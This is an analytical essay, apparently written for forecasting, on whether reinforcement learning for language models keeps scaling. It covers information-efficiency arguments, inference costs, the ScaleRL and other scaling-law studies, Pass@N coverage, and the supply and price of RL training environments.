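Ord also offers a reason why RL should scale badly. In pre-training, a model can learn from every token, but RL with a pass-or-fail check gives it only one result at the end of a rollout that may be thousands of tokens long. Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates the difference in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

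A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 16 bits. A model that knows how common each token is has only about 11 bits per token left to learn, and one that can also use the preceding text has about 3. Ord takes 3 bits per token as typical for most of pre-training. Based on DeepSeek's figures, he assumes that RL rollouts around the time of o1 were longer than 10,000 tokens. If a 10,000-token rollout yields one bit, that is 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than in pre-training.

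As tasks get longer, RL provides less information per token relative to pre-training. METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, allowed o3 about 16 million tokens per attempt, and o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. Ord guesses that such an attempt involves about a million tokens of output. Training on tasks of that length would then provide about a millionth as much information per token as pre-training does. The ratio per FLOP is much the same, because a token takes about 6 FLOP per parameter in pre-training and 8 in RL.

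A pass/fail result carries at most one bit, and only when the model succeeds half the time. At a 10% success rate the average is 0.47 bits, and at 1% it is 0.08. Similarly, in GRPO, the reward provides no learning signal when all the rollouts in a group succeed or all fail.

These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and in pre-training a model may learn much less. Ord raises this and two other reservations. Developers can give partial credit, which conveys more than one bit, although he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. Bits also differ in value. Whether a program works is always relevant to a programmer, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment rarely matters to anyone.

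RL had clearly worked despite its low information rate, but Ord's best guess is that the low rate makes the resulting skills narrower. Pre-training taught models about thousands of subjects that nobody had targeted. He suggests that RL produces deep skill in the areas developers train on and much less elsewhere, as when DeepMind's Atari-playing systems mastered one game without getting better at others. He has no measurements of this effect for language models.

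### Why a constant handicap is not enough

There is a gap between the information argument and the slopes. Suppose a score rises with the logarithm of compute C:

score = a + b × log₁₀(C)

If RL needs k times as much compute as some other method to learn the same amount, C becomes C ÷ k:

score = (a − b × log₁₀(k)) + b × log₁₀(C)

A constant handicap, whether a factor of 30,000 or a million, moves the curve to the right, so RL needs more compute to reach a given score. Each tenfold increase in compute still adds b points. The slope flattens only if the information gained per FLOP keeps falling as training goes on.

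When a reader raised this objection, Ord accepted that his explanation implied a curve of the wrong shape and suggested a fix. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rollouts lengthened roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. If rollouts at step 1,000 are ten times as long as at step 100, the step takes about ten times as much compute. The total compute for n steps is then proportional to 1 + 2 + … + n, or about n² ÷ 2, so the number of steps grows only as the square root of compute. For example, 100 times as much compute allows ten times as many steps. If the score rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, its slope against the logarithm of compute is half what it would be with rollouts of constant length.

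In Ord's chain, RL needs six orders of magnitude of compute where pre-training needs two, a threefold difference. Lengthening rollouts would account for a factor of two, which is much of the gap, and leave a factor of 1.5. This calculation assumes that the model learns about as much from each step as from the last, and it relies on a growth pattern from one model.

A developer could recover the steeper slope by keeping rollouts from growing longer, though the harder tasks that make RL worth scaling tend to need longer rollouts. Overtraining on a limited set of tasks could also flatten the curve, and developers could reduce that by adding tasks. The objector expected RL to need 1.5 to 2 times as many orders of magnitude of compute as pre-training, rather than 3 times as many. On that guess, the RL equivalent of a GPT-sized step is a 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold increase, which is still large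 but much less prohibitive than a million-fold increase.

### How much the old slopes apply now

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) accepts much of Ord's argument. It agrees that adding inference often looks more efficient than adding RL for tasks a model can already solve with enough inference. It even suggests that Ord underestimates inference, because he mostly considers longer reasoning and leaves out methods such as making many attempts and choosing the best.

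The doubts about this case concern the RL slope. Ord read it off a few points on OpenAI's charts, and outsiders don't know the details that scaling trends often depend on. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis, but this is a smaller problem than it seems, because a slope requires only relative compute and Ord's November version reproduces a labelled copy of the o1 charts that confirms the factor of 100. The small number of points remains a problem, as does the lack of RL curves for other benchmarks.

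Epoch AI gives more weight to changes in RL since o1 and o3. When RL was a small part of training costs, OpenAI had little reason to make it efficient, and developers have since improved their methods and training tasks. For example, Epoch AI cites a comparison by Khatri and colleagues in which one RL method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, although at far less compute than o1 or o3 used. Doubling the slope on the o1 chart from 16.5 to 33 points per tenfold increase in compute would eliminate Ord's gap between RL and inference. A method that only halved the compute needed for every score would shift the curve without changing its slope, so Ord's exchange rate would stay the same. His slopes are therefore good evidence about two models from 2024 and 2025, but much weaker evidence about RL as companies practise it now.

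### The falling cost of long reasoning

Ord worries that companies can't spread the cost of inference over more users, because more users mean more inference. Epoch AI replies that the cost of any given level of performance falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or a little over fivefold a year. Epoch estimates the general rate at very roughly 5–10 times a year. At tenfold a year, a job that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

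The 5–10 times figure combines cheaper chips with gains in algorithmic efficiency, such as smaller models that match older large ones and reasoning that takes fewer tokens. It measures the fall in price for a fixed level of performance, so it can't be compared directly with the fourfold annual growth in training compute. It's also uncertain. Ruiloba Portilla estimated that the cost of running one index of benchmarks had fallen by a median of 73 times a year, but a weighted average gave 27 or 32,000 depending on whether it included the performance level affected by o1, which was unusually expensive. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small models trained to imitate larger ones, which tend to be more brittle in ordinary use.

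Falling costs help most with capabilities that models already have. Someone who wants the best available performance still has to pay for the longest reasoning, and Ord claims that the frontier will keep demanding more of it. He roughly estimates that a person who pays about $1 a day for AI might pay $10 for something better, which allows one tenfold increase in inference per question. After that, he expects inference per question to grow only as fast as efficiency improves, which he guesses is about threefold a year. He is doubtful, but less sure, about business uses such as programming, where a model that can finish a much longer job may be worth far more money. If it is, customers would pay for the extra inference, and its cost would do little to slow progress.

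### Problems that inference alone could not solve

The trade-off between RL and inference compute applies only to gains that either can produce. If it held generally, a model with a ten-thousandth of the RL compute could catch up by using 100 times more inference compute. Epoch AI doubts this for harder work, because RL has allowed models to complete tasks, including many of METR's, that earlier models could not complete with any amount of inference. RL can raise the level at which performance stops improving with more inference. Comparing how quickly scores rise with each kind of compute, on a test that both models can partly solve, does not capture that effect.

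Results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) fit this objection. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) tested models from different generations with increasing token budgets and found that newer models gained more from the extra tokens. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task that the best models could complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours to 14, in terms of the time a skilled person would need. With the larger budget, the trend in task length across the past year's models was also about 60% steeper. Part of the apparent progress in models thus appears only with a lot of inference, much as Ord would predict, although the older models could not have made the same use of that inference.

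AISI compared finished models, so its results can't separate the effect of RL from that of better pre-training. The pattern also varies by task. On HealthBench, which covers healthcare, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. Ruiloba Portilla used mostly question-and-answer benchmarks and found that the gain per extra token did not consistently increase over time, although newer models could generally use more tokens before their scores peaked. Long tasks in which a model can test its own work, for example by running code, seem to benefit most.

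Those tasks also take many tokens. AISI found that the number of tokens needed rises with the time a task would take a person, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. If developers must train on rollouts that long before models can use them well, RL's information problem will keep getting worse.

That condition may not hold, according to James Tillman's *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026). Tillman separates inference scaling up to the lengths a model used in RL from inference scaling beyond them, which he calls "compute extrapolation". Suppose a model trained on rollouts of up to 100,000 tokens. Without compute extrapolation, its scores stop improving at about 100,000 tokens, and using a million would waste money. With it, the scores keep rising. Tillman thinks early reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 lacked compute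 extrapolation, and that companies have begun to achieve it only in the past year, perhaps only in some fields.

He sets the boundary N at the compute per task below which 99% of training compute was spent, so that a few unusually long rollouts don't distort the comparison. Two quantities describe how well a model extrapolates beyond N. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops improving. The slope is the rate of improvement above N divided by the rate below it. If a tenfold increase in inference compute adds 15 points below N and 7.5 points above it, the slope is 0.5.

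Extrapolation would change the economics of RL in a way that Ord's charts and information argument don't account for. A developer that can train on 100,000-token rollouts and deploy the model on million-token ones gets ten times as many rewards from the same number of training tokens as one that has to train at full length, though the customer still pays for all million tokens. Tillman expects the ceiling to be highest in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can recognise partial progress, and thinks there may often be no ceiling. Outsiders can't easily test this, because companies don't publish how much compute they use for each training task.

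## The case that better methods keep reinforcement learning scaling

If better methods produce a steeper slope or a higher ceiling than OpenAI's early reasoning models had, RL could stay worth scaling for longer than Ord's factor of 10,000 suggests. The most direct evidence comes from Khatri and colleagues, who did most of their work at Meta. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing RL methods and combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. They also wanted to use short runs to predict a method's performance in long ones, which developers could already do for pre-training but not for RL.

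### Predicting a run from its first half

Most of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and about 53,000 mathematics problems with checkable answers. The team held back 1,000 of the problems and had the model attempt each one 16 times every 100 training steps. Their curves describe the average success rate on those attempts. Since the problem set was fixed, using more RL compute meant training on the same problems again.

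The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips. The team fitted an S-shaped curve to the results from the first 50,000 hours, and the rest of the run stayed close to the curve's extension. They also used the first 16,000 hours of a run with Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model (which sends each token through only part of its network), to predict its results at 45,000 hours. The fitted ceiling was 0.645 for the smaller model and 0.71 for Scout, which overtook the smaller model with a sixth as much RL compute. Three repeats of a shorter run gave ceilings within 0.015 of each other, so the team treats differences below 0.02 as noise.

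The test was easier than a doubling of compute suggests, because on the fitted curve the long run had made about 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 hours and 98% by 100,000. The team's main success was predicting that the curve would flatten, and at what level. That still wasn't trivial, because when they fitted a power law, the usual curve for pre-training, to the same first half, it implied an eventual success rate of 100%, while the real run levelled off near 65%.

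### Ceiling, steepness and midpoint

In the S-shaped law, a run's success rate rises from R₀ towards the ceiling A as compute increases. The run has made half its gain at compute C_mid, and B sets the steepness of the curve. The table shows the success rate for two values of B in a hypothetical run that starts at 0.30, with a ceiling of 0.61 and a midpoint of 2,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Success rate with B = 1 | Success rate with B = 2 |
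|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.328 | 0.303 |
| 2,000 | 0.455 | 0.455 |
| 20,000 | 0.582 | 0.607 |
| 200,000 | 0.607 | 0.610 |

With B = 1, going from 2,000 to 20,000 hours adds about 0.13. The next tenfold increase adds only about 0.025.

A lower C_mid only shifts the curve, while a higher B makes it steeper, which could close Ord's gap between RL and inference. But a higher B also uses up the available gain sooner. With B = 2, going from 2,000 to 20,000 hours adds 0.15, and the next tenfold increase adds only 0.003. Most of the curves that Khatri and colleagues fitted to their larger runs have B between about 1.7 and 2.4, so they look more like the right-hand column. A more efficient method is still worth having, but if A stays the same, the curve flattens at a lower level of compute. To keep large increases in RL compute worthwhile, a developer has to raise A.

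### What raised the ceiling

The team began with a method close to GRPO and changed one thing at a time, in runs of up to 4,000 GPU-hours. One of the largest improvements came from higher numerical precision. The program that generates rollouts and the program that trains on them calculate each token's probability in slightly different ways. The update depends on the ratio of the two results, so it is sensitive to small differences between them. Calculating the model's last layer in 32-bit precision in both programs raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

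Changing the loss function, the formula that turns rewards into weight changes, also raised the ceiling much higher. In GRPO and its variant DAPO, a token whose probability has already shifted too far stops contributing to the update. CISPO, the loss in ScaleRL, keeps the token in the update but limits its weight there. The team also reports higher ceilings from leaving out problems on which all rollouts got the same reward, and from permanently dropping problems that the model solved at least 90% of the time.

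Other changes mainly saved compute. Letting generation continue during weight updates cut idle time, so the model approached nearly the same ceiling sooner. Three ways of scaling the advantages performed about equally well.

This division between raising the ceiling and saving compute became less clear when the team tested the finished recipe, ScaleRL. They reversed one choice at a time and ran each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. All the versions had about the same ceiling, within the margin of error, even those with the old loss or the lower precision. They differed mostly in efficiency. For example, B was 2.01 with CISPO and 1.77 with DAPO.

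So the jump from 0.52 to 0.61 doesn't mean that higher precision adds nine points to every RL run. The original method may have been unstable, and several of the changes may have fixed overlapping faults. The baseline did break down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than a tenth of its rollouts were hitting the length limit. A ceiling fitted to such a run would partly reflect the breakdown. The team kept all the changes anyway, because higher precision helped again on Scout, and CISPO was much less sensitive to its settings.

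Once the recipe was stable, more expensive choices raised the ceiling:

| ScaleRL run | Fitted ceiling | Midpoint (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, rollouts up to about 14,000 tokens, batch size 768 | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| The same with rollouts up to about 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| The same as the first run with batch size 2,048 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 4,242 |

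Longer rollouts and larger batches each added 3.5 points to the ceiling but raised the midpoint more than fourfold. If the first two runs both started at 0.30, their fitted curves would cross at about 35,000 GPU-hours, so a developer who compared them at 16,000 hours would pick the one with the lower ceiling. The S-curve is useful in practice because it can show when a method that looks worse in a short test is the better choice for a long run.

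The results only partly support the optimistic case. Better methods clearly kept runs from stalling, and they made RL several times more efficient. But the gains in the table depend on bigger models, longer rollouts and bigger batches, which all need more compute. After the catch-up, a developer can increase all three only as fast as total training compute and efficiency allow.

### Straight lines and S-curves

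Companies that reported on their RL runs in 2026 described straight lines. In April, Meta wrote that two scores for its model Muse Spark grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of RL steps: the success rate on a single attempt, and the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts. Microsoft AI (2026) describes the RL framework behind MAI-Thinking-1 as "optimized for sustained log-linear climbs over many thousands of steps". A logarithmic law can be written as

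R(C) = R₀ + b × log(C ÷ C_ref)

where b is the slope and C_ref the compute at which the line passes through R₀. Unlike the S-curve, this law has no ceiling.

The two laws conflict less than they seem to. The middle of an S-curve is nearly straight, and Shen and colleagues derive their logarithmic law as a first-order approximation to the S-curve that holds well before saturation. A success rate that rises in a straight line must also bend before it reaches 100%. Meta's chart shows scores on the training data, so the model may not have improved as much on new problems. The chart's horizontal axis counts steps, and each step takes more compute as rollouts get longer.

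Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, tested both laws on the same runs in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both curves to the first 200 steps and then continued training to step 350, which took nearly twice the compute.

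Over the first 200 steps the curves were often almost indistinguishable. After that, the mathematics-only run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run began to level off, so the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores. Adding a modest number of coding problems therefore changed which law predicted better. Extrapolation to twice the compute was reliable for mathematics and for the average of five benchmarks, but noticeably worse for individual benchmarks in coding and planning. Cheng, Huang and colleagues used separate benchmarks, which made their test harder in one respect than ScaleRL's, which used held-out problems from the training set. Separate benchmarks are also closer to what a developer wants to predict.

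Their fits also show that a short run is not enough to estimate the ceiling reliably. After 200 steps, the mixed-data model scored 36.7% on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. Its fitted ceiling was 48.5%, about 12 points higher, when they measured compute in GPU-hours, but only 38.0%, about one point higher, when they counted training steps. The mathematics-only run had a fitted ceiling of 100% on the MATH500 benchmark, the highest value the procedure allowed. The team also derived both laws from a simplified model of RL, but only as approximations over a limited stretch of training. So neither law justifies extrapolating by several orders of magnitude.

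### Larger models and more rollouts

ScaleRL tested only two models. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* covers seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in more than 50 runs on mathematics problems. The study tracks the error rate L, the share of held-out problems that the model gets wrong, and fits

log L = −k × log C + E

where E sets the level of the line and k its slope. If k is 0.1, a tenfold increase in compute cuts errors by about a fifth, for example from 50% to 40%, and the next tenfold increase cuts them to 32%. The slope depends on the number of parameters N:

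k(N) = K_max ÷ (1 + N₀ ÷ N)

N₀ is the size at which k reaches half its maximum, K_max. Larger models therefore gain more from each increase in RL compute, but the advantage levels off. In the study, the improvement fades beyond 32 billion parameters. At small compute budgets, the 32-billion-parameter model did better than the 72-billion one because it could train for more steps with the same compute.

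A developer that scales up its pre-trained models will therefore also get steeper RL curves for a while. But the law can't hold indefinitely, because its only ceiling is a perfect score and the study's own models still made errors when trained to convergence. The power-law fit that Khatri and colleagues rejected also had its ceiling at a perfect score, although they had left the ceiling free to vary.

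RL can also continue for some time on the same problems. With the total number of training examples fixed, a 7-billion-parameter model did almost equally well whether it saw each problem once or 25 times, but it clearly overfit when it saw each one 100 times.

A developer also has to decide how to divide RL compute within a run. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 GPU-hours and three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to study this. They measure compute in rollouts:

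C = B_p × n × M

B_p is the number of problems in each batch, n the number of rollouts per problem and M the number of training steps. For example, with 32 problems per batch, a budget of about a million rollouts allows 4,096 steps at 8 rollouts per problem, or 64 steps at 512.

In these experiments, the best number of rollouts per problem, n, rose with the compute budget and then leveled off. Runs with a small n improved quickly but flattened early, while runs with a larger n kept improving for longer. A plateau can therefore mean that n is too small for the budget. On problems that one of the models initially solved 30–60% of the time, the best n eventually reached 512, and raising it as high as 2,048 didn't help. On problems it solved at most about 6% of the time, the best n stopped rising earlier, because many of the extra rollouts went to problems on which every attempt failed.

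Khatri and colleagues found almost no effect from changing n, but they tried only 8 to 32 rollouts and kept the total batch size fixed.

Large n helps partly because problems interfere with each other. An update that helps with one problem can make the model worse at another, and more rollouts per problem spread the improvement more evenly. The best n also depends on the size of the problem set. With 6,000 of the easier problems, 512 rollouts were best at high compute, but with 500 problems the limit was 256, and 512 led to overfitting. Better allocation thus postpones saturation but doesn't remove it for a fixed model and set of problems.

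### New abilities or better odds

Methods can keep raising the ceiling only if there is something more for RL to teach. One view is that RL makes a model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce, so that pre-training determines what is possible. The other is that RL can add abilities. Researchers often test this with Pass@N, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

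1 − (1 − p)^N

A model with a one-in-a-thousand success rate on a problem will almost always fail in a single attempt, but has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. Results at a high N, the number of attempts, therefore show roughly which problems a model can solve at all.

The single-attempt score can rise while coverage falls. Suppose a base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 1% of the time. Its single-attempt score is 10.5%, and with 1,024 attempts at each problem it will almost certainly solve both. If RL raises the first rate to 80% and lowers the second to zero, the single-attempt score rises to 40%, but the model can now solve only one of the two problems.

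Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in 2025, with gains at small N and losses at large N, according to Cheng, Huang and colleagues. The same year, Liu and colleagues studied prolonged RL on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and reported that RL could expand coverage. The Berkeley experiments produced both results. The table gives the Qwen model's scores before and after RL on mathematics alone.

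| Benchmark | Pass@1 before → after | Pass@1024 before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 73.0% → 87.1% | 97.8% → 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 36.7% → 46.0% | 100.0% → 97.5% |
| CodeContests (coding) | 19.7% → 25.8% | 63.1% → 63.7% |
| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34.0% → 51.0% |

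The two AIME rows are weak evidence for either side because differences this small could easily be chance. Each competition has 30 questions, and each change comes from just two of them. On AIME 2024, the base model solved one of the two once and the other three times in 1,024 attempts, and the trained model never solved either.

BoxNet, in which the model plans how to move boxes to their targets, provides more convincing evidence. Coverage rose by 17 problems out of 100, and by 33 when the training data included coding. Whether coverage rises or falls also depends on the training mix. On CodeContests, adding coding problems raised the single-attempt score to 31.6% but reduced coverage to 60.5%.

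For Google's Gemma model, RL on mathematics lowered the single-attempt score on BoxNet from 9.1% to 7.3% but raised coverage from 16% to 30%. On one problem, Gemma went from no successes in 1,024 attempts to 749. For users, that is a new ability. But RL may have amplified an ability that was already there but very rare, because a problem with no successes in 1,024 attempts could still have a success rate of up to about 0.3%.

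The team also compared the Qwen model's reasoning before and after RL. They collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from each version and used another language model to group the answers by solution strategy. After RL, the average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the post-RL answers used a strategy absent from the 16 pre-RL answers to the same question. Again, 16 samples are too few to show that the base model could never have used it. In the team's mathematical model, a shift in preference among existing strategies can raise or lower coverage on its own, so coverage tests can't settle whether RL adds abilities.

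The IsoCompute results fit a mixture of the two effects. On easier problems, more rollouts mainly made the model more consistent, raising the share of problems it solved on all four of four attempts. On harder problems, they mainly raised the share it solved at least once. On the hardest set, which the base model had failed in all 128 attempts, more rollouts raised the share solved at least once but made the model less consistent.

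Even if RL only reweights what pre-training provided, it has room to improve. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve 90% of the questions in 1,024 attempts, while the trained model solved about a third in one attempt. Making more of those rare successes reliable would be a large gain. But RL's ceiling would then ultimately depend on pre-training. Shen and colleagues found some support for this link in their smallest models, where they could predict the fitted RL ceiling from pre-training performance.

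Transfer between fields also matters, because a developer would get more from each set of tasks if the skills carried over. Ord suspected, without measurements, that RL produces narrow skills, and the results in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* support him. Training on mathematics improved scores on other mathematics tests, barely helped with coding and science, and made the larger models worse at logic puzzles.

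The Berkeley results are less uniform. When both models were trained on the same mathematics data, Qwen's score on the planning benchmark ACPBench rose from 54% to 66%, but its score on a tool-use benchmark fell from 31% to 23%. Gemma's planning score fell from 69% to 65%, and its tool-use score rose from 43% to 53%. Skills evidently carry over in some cases, but researchers can't yet predict which.

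### How far the evidence extends

All these controlled studies used much less compute than the leading companies do. The longest ScaleRL run took about 100,000 GPU-hours on GB200s, roughly what Khatri and colleagues give for DeepSeek-R1-Zero on older chips. On H100s, at the 30% utilisation used earlier, that many hours would be about 10²³ FLOP. Even if the GB200s delivered several times that, the run would be well below the 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP that You's stand-in implies for o3, and more than a hundred times smaller than the largest training runs. The plots in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* end at around 10²⁰ FLOP. New instabilities or abilities that appear only at larger scale could be missing from all these studies.

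The choice of score also affects the shape of the curve. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so any method that works will eventually appear to level off, even if the model would keep improving on harder problems. This limit can't explain ScaleRL's ceilings of 61% to 71%, which are far below 100%, but those ceilings apply to particular models trained repeatedly on a fixed set of problems. A company that keeps adding harder tasks would move from one S-curve to the next, and its overall progress might look close to a straight line. None of these experiments tests that strategy, which depends on a steady supply of suitable tasks.

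It is also unclear how far the laws apply outside mathematics and short coding problems. ScaleRL's rollouts were at most about 32,000 tokens long, and Khatri and colleagues leave longer work with many rounds of tool use to future research. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which looks at RL more generally, argues against expecting scaling laws for arbitrary environments. One reason for caution is that RL data change as the model learns, whereas pre-training text stays the same.

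## The case that training tasks run short before chips do

Pre-training could draw on the text of the whole internet, but RL had no comparable stock of tasks. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) write that developers must build most RL tasks from scratch, often with a lot of labour. Some people in the field therefore expect useful tasks to run short before chips do. A task is useful only while the model sometimes solves it and sometimes fails, so as a model improves, its developer must replace old tasks as well as add more.

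### How tasks wear out

GRPO learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all get the same reward. If the model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, the chance that a group of N rollouts contains both a success and a failure is

1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N

*CoScale-RL* (Chen, Gao and Wu, 2026) calculates the average number of rollouts that contribute to learning by multiplying N, the number of rollouts in a group, by the probability that the group contains both successes and failures. With 16 rollouts and a 1% success rate, the chance of no success is 0.99¹⁶, or about 85%, so on average only 2.4 of the 16 rollouts contribute. The average is the same at a 99% success rate, where about 85% of groups contain no failure.

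| Success rate on the task | Groups of 16 with no success | Groups of 16 with no failure | Groups that teach something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | almost none | 2% |
| 1% | 85% | almost none | 15% |
| 10% | 19% | almost none | 81% |
| 50% | almost none | almost none | nearly all |
| 90% | almost none | 19% | 81% |
| 99% | almost none | 85% | 15% |

A task is therefore too hard at first, then useful, and eventually too easy. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) finds that the learning signal from a group of rollouts is largest at a 50% success rate.

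More compute helps with tasks that are too hard for the model, but not much with tasks it already solves almost every time. At a 1% success rate, generating 189 rollouts instead of 16 gives an 85% chance of at least one success, for about twelve times the compute. At 0.1%, Chen and colleagues think a stable update may take 10,000 rollouts or more. Extra rollouts would also find the rare failures on a task that the model solves 99% of the time, but fixing them can raise its success rate on that task by at most one percentage point.

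*EP-GRPO* (2026) examined an ordinary GRPO run on the MATH dataset, with eight rollouts per group. A training step taught the model nothing when all eight rollouts got the same reward, and the share of such steps rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late in it. The increase is modest, and it doesn't distinguish tasks that had become too easy from tasks that were always too hard.

Developers try to keep tasks in the useful range. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI developers for Epoch AI's newsletter, heard that buyers want the model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A task with no successes may be impossible, so someone has to check it. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks with success rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, so that the hardest become learnable as training goes on, and dropping a task when its rate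 reaches around 70%. At that rate, nearly every group of 16 attempts still includes both successes and failures, so the model could learn more from the task. Developers who drop it then presumably do so because the model learns more from harder tasks for the same compute.

Harder tasks also take more work to build. Jerry Wu is chief executive of Halluminate, which sells environments for financial work. He told Shao (2026), in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*, that the complexity of its environments has to roughly double every six to eight months to keep pushing the best models. He counts longer rollouts, harder reasoning and more files as complexity. Wu is estimating the need for a product he sells, but his estimate fits the arithmetic.

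### Many identical attempts

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argues that a domain must be "grindable" as well as automatically checkable to be suitable for RL. He means that a developer can run many attempts in parallel against a simulator that behaves the same way every time and can restart from the same point.

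Coding meets both conditions. A developer can take a software project with a missing feature, make a thousand identical copies, and set an agent to work in each. Computer use, in which a model operates ordinary websites and applications, often meets only the first. Checking whether an agent ordered the right item is easy, but a thousand agents can't practise the same purchase on Amazon's website, because Amazon would detect and block them. Barber and Denain report that Amazon has blocked most AI agents and sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over its shopping tool.

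Patel thinks the lack of simulators is an underrated reason why computer use has improved more slowly than coding. He gives two other reasons, that good visual data is scarcer in pre-training and that video fills a model's context faster, so the slower progress doesn't show how much the lack of simulators matters by itself. He accepts that the problem may be temporary. Developers can train models on copies of Slack or Gmail. These take a lot of labour to build now, but he expects computer use to improve quickly once models can build accurate copies themselves.

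His argument is harder to answer for work that no simulator can reproduce, such as building a business, winning a court case or getting a candidate elected. The result may take months or years, and nobody can rerun an election a thousand times, changing one decision each time, to find out which decision mattered. People learn from a few such experiences, but current models need far more.

Company records can supply some of the missing outcomes. OOAK, a Paris startup, licenses emails, chats and project files and turns them into training environments. *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue* (Shao, 2026) gives the example of an inventory order that OOAK can link to records of whether the goods reached the warehouse. Such records show the outcome of what the employees did, but not what would have happened if a model had acted differently.

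In a second essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues more broadly that AI has improved mainly because developers have added more and better data. He includes RL in this account because the model's successful attempts become new training data. RL works only if the model already has some chance of success, so developers also pay people to write examples and scoring guides. Patel estimates that each skill takes hundreds of experts or more, even one as narrow as turning old documents into polished Word files.

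His evidence is partly indirect. He cites an Epoch AI finding that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. He argues that competitors catch up quickly because they can copy data by collecting a model's answers, which doesn't work for training methods. But competitors can also catch up by reading published research or hiring people who know the methods. On his account, compute still matters because developers use it to turn tasks into training data, but his claim implies that compute without new tasks would produce little new data.

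### Prices, buyers and quality

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees said a task costs $200 to $2,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put the price of a good copy of a complicated product such as Slack at about $300,000, though one such environment can support hundreds of tasks. A developer pays four or five times as much for exclusive use.

These prices are not high compared with the cost of training. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimate that the compute for one task costs $480 per training run, assuming 64 rollouts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens. If the developer uses the task in five runs, the total is $2,400. They conclude that developers should pay a few thousand dollars for a good task, because a poor one wastes the compute. All three work at Mechanize, which sells environments,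 and they value compute at the price xAI charged customers for Grok 4, which may be well above a developer's own cost. Most of the prices that Barber and Denain heard were below the predicted few thousand dollars.

Total spending leads to a similar conclusion. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. They put OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute for 2026 at about $19 billion. A developer with that budget could multiply its spending on tasks several times without giving up much compute, if someone could supply tasks worth buying.

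Most of the leading developers seem to buy environments, though nobody publishes a full count of buyers. Wu says four of the top five American developers of closed models are paying customers of Halluminate. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments in January 2026. They believe Anthropic works with more than a dozen and OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies. They also think the data company Surge sells to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai.

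Suppliers have expanded quickly. The Information reports, from one unnamed source, that the annualised revenue of the environment company Fleet rose from $1 million to more than $60 million in well under two years. OOAK's chief executive claims more than $100 million for a company of about 30 people. Both figures extrapolate a few months of sales to a full year, so revenue may not stay at those levels, but the growth shows that money can bring new suppliers into the market.

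In February, Chetan Rane, head of product for agents and RL environments at Scale AI, an older data company, said that more than half of the company's training work involved RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). On its product page, Scale uses a narrower measure and says that "nearly half" of its new data-training projects involve RL environments. Scale sells this work, so it gains from the impression that everyone is moving to it. It also may not be a typical supplier, since several developers mostly stopped using it after Meta absorbed much of the company, according to Kourabi and Patel. The shift is evidence of demand for RL tasks, but it doesn't show that they are in short supply.

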